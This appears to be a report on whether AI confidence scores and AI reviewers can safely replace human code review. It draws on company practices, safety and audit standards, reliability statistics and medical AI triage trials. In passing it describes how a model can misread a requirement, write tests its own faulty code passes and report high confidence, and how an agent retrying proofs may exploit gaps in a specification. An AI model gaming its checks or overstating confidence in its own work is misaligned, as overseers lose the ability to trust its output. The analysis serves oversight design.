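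Anthropic recommends that most customers first run the tool in a mode that records its decisions without acting on them, much as Vercel did in its first phase. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that Anthropic also warns the tool "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". A trial in this mode is useful only if people keep reviewing the same changes and compare their verdicts with the tool's. A few weeks of agreement would be weak evidence that the tool catches rare, serious faults.

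In Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, a developer describes a client team's new, simpler policy, which treats an AI tool's approval as enough to merge. This policy relies much more on the AI reviewer than Meta's or Anthropic's does, unless the team also limits which changes it applies to or can undo them quickly. The developer regrets losing a good way to learn about unfamiliar parts of the system.

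### How much rests on the model's confidence

None of the three companies reports how many changes each check stopped, so nobody can calculate what percentage each check contributed. But their descriptions show what would happen without a confidence score.

| | What qualifies a change | Confidence score | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Source and track record, excluded code, risk score, AI reviewer's categories | At least 8 out of 10 | Staged release, monitoring, rollback |
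| Vercel | AI label, two fixed rules, author's choice | None | Rollback; some features switched off |
| Claude Code team | AI risk tier, second classifier, protected code | None described | Employees first, staged release, off switches |

Vercel's gate doesn't use a confidence score, so removing scores wouldn't change how it works. At Meta, removing the 8-out-of-10 rule would admit additional diffs only if the AI reviewer had placed them entirely in safe categories and they had passed the other checks. The rule might still be a useful precaution, but the published results don't show how many faults it catches.

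All three companies do trust AI models to identify what kind of change is being made. Models appear to be much better at this than at judging whether code is correct. Vercel's figures imply an AUROC of about 0.96 for its classifier, which is the chance that it ranks a random security change as riskier than a random styling change, counting ties as half. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, agents judging whether finished patches worked had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.64.

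The comparison makes the classifier look better than it is, since changes to security and changes to colours are easy to tell apart. A refactoring that accidentally alters how the program behaves is harder to spot. Both Meta and Vercel treat refactorings as low risk, so a person or a tool has to catch the ones that change behaviour. Meta's AI reviewer looks for such mistakes, while Vercel's classifier mainly judges the area and type of the change.

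Tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on a model's assessment of the code, and both Meta and the Claude Code team block merges when required tests fail. But tests written for existing behaviour may not cover new behaviour, which is one reason to favour changes that aren't supposed to alter behaviour.

Staged release and quick reversal reduce the loss $L$ from an incorrect change, but unlike the other checks, they don't make the change any more likely to be correct. Suppose a defect would cost \$20,000 if it reached every user. If a review costs \$100 and catches half of all defects, skipping it pays only when the change has at least a 99% chance of being correct. If the company releases the change to a tenth of its users first and always catches the defect there, the loss falls to about \$2,000 and the threshold to 90%. The number of clean cases needed to support the threshold then falls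 from 300 to 30, without any improvement in the company's confidence scores.

The benefit shrinks quickly if some defects escape the first stage. If the company notices only half of them in time, the average loss is \$11,000 and the threshold rises back to about 98%. Crashes and broken pages tend to show up early, but a slow leak of customer data may go unnoticed until the change has reached every user.

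Meta has extensive automated testing and releases changes gradually, and Adams and colleagues warn that its results may not carry over to places without these safeguards. A team that releases to all its customers at once, or whose software runs on devices it can't easily update, would face a much larger loss from the same mistake.

Rolling back a change restores the old code, but it doesn't retrieve leaked passwords, return money sent to the wrong account or repair records that the faulty code has already overwritten. For this kind of reason, Vercel has a person review changes to payments, data integrity and security, however confident a model is that they are correct.

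## Why do safety-critical and regulated fields require a check whatever the score?

Meta sends any code change in scope for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to a human reviewer, however low its risk score. Most of the main rules for aircraft software, industrial safety systems, cars, card payments, high-risk AI and licensed engineering require somebody to make a particular check, with no exception for a high confidence score. Others require a controlled process and let the company decide how much of it to automate. None of them forbids companies to rely on a confidence score or mentions a model's confidence in code it has written.

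### Aircraft, factories and cars

Aviation regulators in the US and Europe accept DO-178C, a guidance document from the standards body RTCA, as a way to show that aircraft software is fit to certify. A separate safety assessment puts each piece of software in one of five levels, according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. Developers must meet more objectives at higher levels, including some "with independence", which means that someone other than an item's developer must verify it. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists how many objectives apply at each level and how many of them require independence.

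| Level | Worst effect | Tolerable failure rate per hour | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | – | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | – | 0 | 0 |

The failure rates apply to the aircraft's systems, and DO-178C doesn't require developers to show that their software meets them. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C. At Level B, someone other than the developer must check that the source code complies with its detailed requirements, that the algorithms are accurate, and that tests have exercised every statement and decision. At Level C, developers may check the source code against its requirements themselves.

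A tool can replace the second person in an independent check if its check is equivalent, according to *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from LDRA, which sells verification tools. If a person does the check, they can work in the same department as the developer. But at the top two levels, whoever writes the source code may not write the tests based on its detailed requirements. A coding agent that wrote both would break this rule, whatever confidence it reported.

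A tool must pass a formal qualification before it can replace a check, as the next section explains. A booklet by Pothon for the software company AdaCore describes the alternative of using an unqualified tool and verifying everything it produces. A coding agent may therefore write flight software, as long as its output goes through the usual checks.

DO-178C comes closest to judging scores in a passage, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, about methods that predict reliability from facts about development, such as the software's structure or how quickly people find defects. DO-178C offers no guidance on these methods because their results did not deserve confidence when its committee wrote the standard. Meta's Diff Risk Score also makes predictions from facts about development, so it would probably get no credit under DO-178C. But the standard does not ban such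 methods, and a company could in principle try to persuade the certifying authority to accept the score.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, also require more independent assessors as the danger grows. At the lowest of IEC 61508's four levels, a colleague who didn't work on the system can assess its safety, but at the highest, the assessor must come from an independent organisation. ISO 26262 has a similar scale, and at the top, the assessor's management, resources and authority must be separate from those of the team releasing the product. These assessors examine the safety work as a whole, including plans, analyses and test results, but neither standard requires them to read every code change.

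IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both use probabilities or the word "confidence", but not for a model's estimate of its own work. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of the finished software, most strongly at the highest safety integrity level. In ISO 26262, the confidence a company needs in a tool depends on how much harm the tool's errors could do and how likely somebody is to notice them.

### Card payments and company audits

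The payment card standard PCI DSS requires businesses that handle card data to review custom software for vulnerabilities before release (requirement 6.2.3, reproduced on the website WithPCI). The review can be manual, automated or both. For manual reviews only, WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* also requires a reviewer who didn't write the code and knows secure coding, followed by management approval. Its aim is a process that nobody can bypass.

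The standard's code-review requirement doesn't always need a human reader, and a company could use an AI reviewer or a static analyser instead. A confidence score alone probably wouldn't meet the requirement. The assessor has to look at actual changes for evidence that the company reviewed each one as the requirement describes, and a score of 0.98 doesn't show that any person or program looked for vulnerabilities. A gate that sends some changes to people and others to an AI reviewer is harder to classify, because the assessor might treat the AI route as a way to bypass the manual review.

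An organization's own policy can be stricter than the standard. Stanford University's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews Policy*, written for PCI compliance, requires someone other than the author to review every code change. The policy cites Requirement 6.5 for secure coding, which appears to be the numbering of an earlier version of the standard. Engineers who hear that "PCI requires a second reviewer" may therefore be following a rule their employer could change.

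SOC 2 leaves even more to the company. It is an audit report that service companies, such as cloud providers, show to their customers. Its criteria require a company to authorise, test and approve changes but don't name manual code review. The auditor checks whether the company followed the controls it described. If one control is "a second engineer approves every change", merging an unread change violates it, however high the score. The company could instead describe an automated gate and show that it works. Meta's exclusion may have a similar origin, since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to assess their controls over financial reporting but doesn't mention code review.

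### High-risk AI and engineers' seals

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and stop the system. This lets them intervene but doesn't oblige them to review every output.

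The Act is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, requiring at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Such systems typically report how similar two faces are, and the rule makes no exception for a near-perfect match. Of all the rules here, this one comes closest to banning decisions based on a score alone. The only exception is that EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate. The rule exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences, according to Recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

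Article 14 will rarely determine who reviews code. A coding assistant isn't high-risk just because it writes software. If a company sells an AI system that ranks job applicants, the article protects the applicants by giving the system's users control over its rankings, but it doesn't regulate who approves the company's pull requests.

In the US, a licensed engineer who seals the plans for a bridge or building must have been in responsible charge of the work, which the model licensing law defines as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans prepared without their direction and control. Neither text mentions confidence scores. An engineer can use software without repeating each calculation by hand, but a high score wouldn't make up for a lack of supervision. Most programmers aren't licensed engineers,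 so the duty to supervise affects AI-written code mainly when the code is part of sealed engineering work.

### Failures too rare to test for

Even a limit as strict as 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

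Testing can't show that software is this reliable. In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Its average time to failure is

$$\mu = \frac{10}{-\ln(1-10^{-9})} \approx 10^{10} \text{ hours}$$

or about 1.1 million years. Testing $n$ copies at once divides the expected wait for the first failure by $n$. With 10 copies the wait is about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 it is still 114 years. A single failure would also give only a rough estimate of the rate.

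Littlewood and Strigini asked what a team could conclude from a test with no failures. If the team starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and the software runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours is

$$\Pr(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, the chance is one half, so a team must already have observed a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of another billion. Under the 3/n rule, it needs 3 billion failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

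Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the common ones appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from another program, in which testers had removed six bugs. On that trend, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 removals, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

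These calculations are about running software, and a confidence score is about a single change, but rare failures affect the score too. Calibrating it requires past changes correctly labelled as good or faulty, and rare failures make those labels unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. A change containing such a fault would pass its tests, and the team would record it as correct. On 10,000 machines running continuously, the same fault would cause about two errors a year. A score could therefore be perfectly calibrated against test results and still give no information about the faults that matter most in an aircraft.

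Even with perfect labels, there would be too many changes to check. Suppose an aircraft system receives 1,000 changes over its lifetime, and its maker accepts a 1% chance that at least one of them introduces a catastrophic fault. Each change can then have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of introducing one. Verifying that rate would take around 300,000 changes without a catastrophic fault.

Faster computers have relaxed these limits somewhat. If 10,000 simulated copies each ran at 100 times normal speed, Butler and Finelli's 114 years would shrink to about 14 months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that simulation now allows far more testing, but the results depend on whether the test equipment works properly and can detect wrong answers. A simulator that never produces a certain kind of sensor failure won't show how the software handles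 it, however long it runs.

The same argument counts against human reviewers. Nobody has shown that they leave fewer than one dangerous fault in 100,000 changes, and the avionics inspections described earlier missed about a third of the defects. A careful development process with a good record doesn't settle the matter either. If a process has produced an ultra-reliable system in all $n$ of its past projects, and the team had no other information to begin with, the chance that it succeeds again is

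$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After 20 successes, that is about 95%. Even this is generous, because nobody could have confirmed that the earlier 20 systems were ultra-reliable.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that the practices recommended in standards such as IEC 61508 work. Given the lack of proof, some safety experts had wanted to give up on failure probabilities for software and adopt better practices, while others had said that DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, was right to certify software without such probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini replied that choosing between two sets of practices still depends on a question of probability, namely which set leads to fewer accidents.

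So the impossibility of testing for rare failures is a good reason to distrust a very high score, but not a reason to trust a reviewer's approval. A better argument for reviews is that they look for faults directly, so they can provide evidence that software contains no dangerous fault at all. Littlewood and Strigini call this the probability of perfection. It helps because

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \Pr(\text{fault present}) \times \Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{fault present})$$

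Suppose a reactor's shutdown software has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous fault. If testing shows that even faulty software would fail at most once in 10,000 emergencies, the chance of failure in an emergency is at most one in a million. Neither the 1% estimate nor the testing could establish that figure alone.

A calibrated confidence score also estimates the chance that code has no fault, so in principle it could supply the first number. But the scores in earlier sections predict whether code passes its tests, a much weaker standard than having no dangerous fault.

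Butler instead argues, on a NASA web page, that the limits of testing leave developers of life-critical systems no choice but to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini value proofs but warn that a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings. If the description leaves something out, the product can be dangerous even though the proof is correct.

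### Can a system check its own work?

According to NASA's software handbook, development teams can't be completely objective about their own work, partly because it is uncomfortable to consider being wrong. Even without that discomfort, a model can misread a requirement. If it reads "below 500 feet" as "above 500 feet", it may write the wrong code, write tests that the wrong code passes, and report high confidence in both. LDRA describes the purpose of independence in DO-178C as preventing one misinterpretation from affecting both the product and its verification.

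The rule also applies to the tools that do the checking. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024) explains that, for the two most demanding classes of tool, the developers should not write the tool's acceptance tests.

Having several models check each other may add little safety if they tend to fail on the same inputs. Engineers once hoped to make software safe in a similar way, by having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli calculate the effect if each version failed on one input in a million. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. At one input per second, the system's chance of failing in an hour would be about 1 in 100 million. If the failures were not independent, that chance could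 be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For highly reliable systems, testing can't rule out this problem. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, versions fail together 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, but a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure.

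Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately developed versions of a program will fail together if some inputs are harder than others. The same applies to a coding model and a separate checker. Suppose 90% of changes are easy and 10% are hard. The coding model gets 1% of the easy changes and 30% of the hard ones wrong, and the checker misses 5% of the faults in easy changes and 50% of those in hard ones. On average, the model's error rate is 3.9% and the checker's miss rate is 9.5%. About 1.5% of all changes will contain an undetected fault, which is about four times the 0.37% obtained by multiplying the two averages, because the checker is weakest on the hard changes, where the model makes most of its mistakes.

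But human programmers wrote Knight and Leveson's 27 versions, so using people doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, people and the AI reviewer tended to struggle with the same bugs, though each caught many that the other didn't.

The case for independence therefore applies most strongly when the score comes from the model that wrote the code. It still allows automated checks that work differently, such as tests somebody else derived from the requirements, and DO-178C accepts such tools once they are qualified. The guidance predates coding agents, so it doesn't address whether a second session of the same model counts as a different developer. Given the purpose of the rule, it probably shouldn't, because both sessions could misread the requirement in the same way.

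### What a good average leaves out

Safety rules start from how bad the result of a fault could be, which calibration doesn't measure. If 10,000 changes score 0.999 and 10 of them are faulty, the score is perfectly calibrated whether all ten faults are spelling mistakes or one of them disables a car's brakes. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets the level of scrutiny by the worst effect a failure could have, before there is any code to score.

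The cost rule from the section on thresholds partly allows for severity. If a fault would cost \$1 billion, and a review costs \$10,000 and catches half of all faults, skipping the review pays only when a change has more than a 99.998% chance of being correct. Verifying that chance would take about 150,000 cases without a fault. But the rule treats one loss of \$1 billion as equal to a million losses of \$1,000. A regulator may reasonably reject that equivalence when the large loss means the deaths of everyone on a plane.

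Good results on tested cases provide less assurance about the cases in between for software than in other fields of engineering. A beam that holds 10 tonnes and 30 tonnes will also hold 20, and its designer can guard against the worst case with a safety margin, by making it stronger than it needs to be. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software doesn't behave this way, since a program can give the right answer for 10 and 30 and crash at 20.

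Human review doesn't limit the worst case either, since reviewers can miss a catastrophic fault as well as a trivial one. Limiting the damage that any software fault can do is more dependable. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate safety mechanism. Littlewood and Strigini also recommend keeping safety functions in small subsystems, apart from everything else. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that engineers must design systems they can analyse, with few interacting parts that fail in simple ways.

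Separating critical software from the rest could also let a confidence score replace human review for more changes. If a train's braking software runs on its own computer and accepts no commands from the passenger information screens, a faulty change to the screens can't stop the brakes from working. The operator could let an automated gate approve changes to the screens based on the score and keep independent checks for the brakes. The gate would need to follow a fixed boundary between the two systems, because a model might misclassify a change.

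### Who answers for the decision?

Unlike a model, a named engineer can lose their licence, pay damages or appear before an inquiry, so they have a reason to look carefully and to refuse approval. Naming an engineer also helps settle who is liable. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a high-risk system causes harm, it will matter how far the person overseeing it followed the instructions.

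But people can sign off on work without properly checking it, as the earlier evidence on approvals without comment suggests. Someone who signs 200 changes a day may take the blame for a fault they had no realistic chance of finding. People interviewed by IAPP stress that oversight works only if overseers have the training to notice a problem and the authority to act on it.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check whether oversight is real, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure its effect. A checklist could confirm that each change had a qualified reviewer with a reject button. An experiment could slip known faults into the reviewer's normal work and count how many the reviewer misses. If a reviewer caught all of 30 planted faults, the 3/n rule would put the miss rate for faults of that kind below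 about 10%. A team could also run the same faults through its gate, which would compare the gate with the reviewer much more fairly than assuming that the human check works.

A person can be accountable for changes without reading each one. A manager could approve the gate, set its threshold, review samples and answer for whatever it lets through. That arrangement might satisfy a SOC 2 auditor if the company describes it as a control and follows it. It would be harder to reconcile with responsible charge, because an engineer who reviews only one plan in twenty has not personally supervised the rest.

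### What an auditor can reconstruct

After an accident or during a routine audit, someone who wasn't there has to work out why a change was approved. DO-178C helps by requiring written evidence for every objective, including the results of each verification. According to LDRA, applicants must also keep a table that traces every requirement to the check that covers it. Holloway and Graydon found that the whole case for a system's safety depends on the accuracy of these records, although DO-178C doesn't require developers to show that every part is accurate.

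A stored score of 0.97 adds very little to such a record, because it doesn't show which requirement or evidence the model used. Running the model again may give a different score, and the vendor may have withdrawn that version. The auditor could confirm that the change met the threshold, but not that anyone had a good reason to think it was safe.

An automated gate can still leave a better record than many human reviews. It can store the exact code, the model version, the prompt, the test results, the findings and the threshold in force that day, while a human approval without comment records only a name and a time. A company that wants its gate to pass an audit should record the evidence behind each score and link it to the requirements, as it would for a human check.

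Even then, the company may struggle to show that its gate is an adequate substitute. Holloway and Graydon often couldn't find a stated reason for an objective in DO-178C or its supporting documents. Members of the committee that wrote DO-178C largely agreed that the objectives were necessary but disagreed about why, and they disagreed even more about why each applied at one level and not another. When an objective has no agreed purpose, an applicant can't easily prove that a new method achieves it.

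In 2018, the FAA was exploring an optional alternative to the long list of objectives. Applicants would argue, with evidence, that their software had a few "overarching properties". A company could then at least submit its gate's record as evidence for an assessor to judge.

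## Has any high-stakes field let a score reduce human checking?

Medicine has used AI scores to reduce human checking in two ways that resemble a gate on code review. Some Swedish breast screening programmes use a score to decide whether one or two radiologists read a scan, and European hospitals can buy software that reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Aircraft developers can also skip certain checks on code that a program generated, but only after someone has verified the program.

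### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a randomised trial of AI-supported reading as an alternative. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to either double reading or reading with AI support.

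In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had set the scale so that each score would cover about a tenth of scans, which means a 7 isn't a 70% chance of cancer. Scans that scored 10, or that the software failed to score, went to the usual two radiologists, and the rest went to one. Only 7.2% of scans scored 10, so more than nine in ten had a single reader.

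| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. The data on interval cancers, in the last row, took much longer to collect. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear scan, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They are the closest equivalent to defects that escape review, although some grow quickly and may not have been visible on the scan.

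Before the trial, the researchers decided that AI support would pass if it raised the rate of interval cancers by less than 20%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reports a rate 0.88 times that of the control group, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI support passed narrowly, because the upper limit was just below 1.20. The difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There is stronger evidence that AI support found a larger share of all cancers (80.5% against 73.8%).

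Radiologists in the trial's AI group could see the score and, after reading a scan themselves, could display the AI's marks on suspicious areas. This may have helped them find more cancers than the missing second reader would have, so the trial doesn't show what that reader would have added. A software team that copied only the triage, without giving its remaining reviewer similar help, couldn't expect the same result.

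Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the score, hoping to make them more alert on high-risk scans and less prone to false alarms on low-risk ones. The radiologists didn't always follow the score. They were told to recall women whose scans were in the highest-risk group, about 1% of all scans, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9%.

Germany and Denmark have had similar results. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Denmark's national programme found more cancers after introducing AI and cut the reading workload by a third. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the groups of women may explain part of the gains.

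A software team would struggle to run a trial as demanding as MASAI. MASAI's researchers calculated that they needed 100,000 women to test for a 20% increase in an event that affects fewer than two women in 1,000. Vercel reverted about 0.4% of its reviewed low-risk changes. At that rate, the same test would need about 45,000 changes, which is roughly the total number of pull requests in Vercel's largest codebase over two years.

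### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, developed by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports some chest X-rays without a human reader. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, it analyses chest X-rays of adults and writes and signs the report if it finds no abnormality. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* gives two reasons for this limit. Radiologists often disagree about subtle abnormalities, and they know the patient's history, while the software has only the image.

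ChestLink received European certification as a Class IIb medical device in 2022. Its maker, Oxipit, said it had by then processed more than 500,000 X-rays in pilot hospitals with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors (AuntMinnie, *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*). Sectra, a Swedish medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 and says the certificate still permits sales in the European Economic Area (Sectra, 2026). Sectra was still seeking approvals for other markets that spring.

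Plesner, Müller and colleagues independently evaluated the software on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals (*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*). Three specialist radiologists decided which X-rays were abnormal. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99.1%, while the hospitals' original reports had caught 72%. The software cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays.

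The software cleared 130 X-rays, of which 120 were normal and 10 were abnormal, so 7.7% of those it cleared were abnormal. The 99.1% is therefore not the share of cleared X-rays that were normal. One of the ten abnormal X-rays showed a critical abnormality. If radiologists had read the 130 X-rays and caught abnormalities at their usual rate, they would have found about seven of the ten, though abnormalities that the software missed may also be harder for people to see.

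A gate needs to keep this failure rate among accepted cases low, and the rate depends heavily on the share of all cases that are abnormal. The table shows the same calculation for two other studies, of different software, from a review by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*.

| Setting | Abnormal X-rays | Abnormal ones flagged | Abnormal among those cleared |
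|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 72% | 99.1% | 7.7% |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 96.2% | 0.08% |
| Several sites in India | 0.3% | 66.7% | 0.10% |

The Indian system missed a third of all abnormal X-rays, yet only one in 1,000 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, because nearly everyone was healthy. A gate on code can look safe for the same reason. If almost every change is correct, few of the changes it passes will fail, even if it is poor at recognising faulty ones. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, most of the agents' patches failed, so their situation was more like that of the Danish hospitals.

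A larger British study of ChestLink covered 82,761 X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* reports that the software cleared about 10,000 of them. Clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 of these, and the researchers judged 15 to be clinically significant, or about one in every 650 cleared X-rays. The comparison can't reveal abnormalities that both the software and the clinicians missed.

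The overall evidence for such systems is uneven. Of the 11 studies that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed, only two followed X-rays as they came in, and the reviewers rated five, including the Danish one, as having a high risk of bias. They still conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use. The strongest real-world result they cite comes from an earlier study that Vasilev also led.

Even if the software is certified, the law may not let a hospital use it this way. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) says that autonomous reporting is currently illegal in the UK because the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign the final report. It also points out that a patient with a normal X-ray may still need follow-up, such as a CT scan for a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss.

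Oxipit recommends introducing ChestLink in three steps. The hospital first runs it on old X-rays, then lets it write preliminary reports that staff check, and finally lets it report alone. After the last step, the hospital no longer has a radiologist's report to compare with the software's. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. The sample would have to be large to detect serious mistakes. If such mistakes occur at the British rate of about 0.15%, a hospital that re-read 500 cleared X-rays would have nearly an even chance of finding none.

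### Qualifying the tool

Aircraft software has a formal process for replacing a human check with a tool. If developers use a tool to skip or automate a check that DO-178C requires, and don't verify the tool's output, the tool must meet a companion standard, DO-330. That standard sets five levels of qualification, with level 1 the strictest. The level depends on how critical the software is and what an error in the tool could do.

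| What the tool does | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software, so it could insert a fault | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Automates a check, and its result also justifies skipping other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Automates a check only | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Code generators belong in the first row. An engineer draws the control logic as a diagram in a language with exact rules, and the generator translates it into C. The software company Ansys, for example, sells a generator called KCG along with evidence to support its qualification at level 1. At that level, the tool's developers have to verify it about as thoroughly as they would the most critical flight software. They specify what it must produce for every permitted construct, trace its code to those requirements and test it.

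In return, an aircraft maker can stop reviewing the generated C code against the diagram. Engineers still have to review the diagram, because the generator will reproduce any mistake in it. They also still test the compiled program, because the compiler could introduce a fault. The credit applies to one version of the generator with particular settings. If the vendor changes the generator, someone has to work out what the change affects and repeat that part of the verification.

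A language model that writes code from English instructions can't easily qualify, because nobody can specify the correct output for every prompt. An instruction to "handle missing sensor readings sensibly" could lead to many different programs, and no document defines which are right. Developers also can't trace a model's billions of weights to individual requirements. They could freeze an open model and make it return the same code for the same prompt every time, but a slight change in wording might still produce different code, so passing 10,000 test prompts would give little assurance about the next one.

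An AI reviewer would face lower formal requirements than an AI programmer. It can miss a fault but can't insert one, so it would probably belong in one of the lower rows of the table. Level 5 mainly requires the developers to define what the tool must detect and show that it does so, without examining how it works inside. But a tool that replaced a review of code against its requirements would have to reliably find departures from them, and the best AI reviewer in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. A confidence score is even harder to qualify, because it doesn't identify any particular kind of fault that a test could check for.

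A developer can avoid the problem by not seeking credit for the model. The model could draft the diagram, an engineer could review it as usual, and a qualified generator could then produce the code. The engineer would still check the model's work, but as a diagram, which is usually easier to understand than the code.

### A proof instead of a score

With a machine-checked proof, engineers can accept code from an unreliable author. Someone first writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the code must do. The model then writes the code and a proof that it meets the specification. A conventional program called a proof checker checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

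A specification for sorting a list of numbers must require the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same numbers as the input. A valid proof that a program meets this specification covers every possible list, including lists that no test has tried. If the specification omitted the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list could be validly proved to meet it.

Even a calibrated score of 0.97 doesn't show which 3% of the outputs with that score are wrong, whereas a proof applies to the individual program. A proof also doesn't depend on the model's past success rate, so the team can change models without collecting new cases. Repeated attempts are less dangerous than with a score, because a sound proof checker never accepts a false proof, however many times an agent tries. The agent may still find a gap in the specification.

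The remaining uncertainty is mainly about the specification. If one specification in 50 leaves out something important, up to 2% of the proved programs could be faulty. That would be low enough to skip further review in the \$2,000 case but 100 times too high in the \$1 million case. So a person has to check the specification, and the proof saves them work only if the specification is simpler than the code. The proof may also depend on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and any libraries the program uses.

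Aviation already accepts formal proofs in place of some software reviews and tests. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows this if developers justify the method and its assumptions. The proof checker may need qualification under DO-330, but it is a fixed program with a precisely defined task, so it fits that standard much better than a language model does.

Most everyday changes have no specification, and writing one could take longer than reviewing the code. Refactoring is an exception because the old code can serve as the specification. The new code has to behave identically, and a tool can sometimes prove that it does. Chip designers routinely use such tools to confirm that an optimised circuit behaves like the original. Equivalence is harder to prove for ordinary software, especially if it depends on a network or a database, but a proof would address the main danger of merging refactorings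 without review, which is an unintended change in behaviour.

### What AI-written code can match

The three cases have several conditions in common, which the table compares with AI-written code.

| | Breast screening | ChestLink | Qualified code generator | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | One disease, one type of scan | Clears only normal chest X-rays of adults | Translates one exact language into another | Possible for selected kinds of change |
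| Fixed system | One AI version throughout the trial | Certified product | One version with set options | Possible if the team freezes the model and prompt |
| Outcomes become known | Biopsies and a cancer registry | Only if someone re-reads the X-ray or the patient returns | Tests of the generated code, then service records | Partly |
| Evidence from the setting of use | Randomised trial within a screening programme | Trial run at each hospital | Tests for the project's own configuration | Possible |
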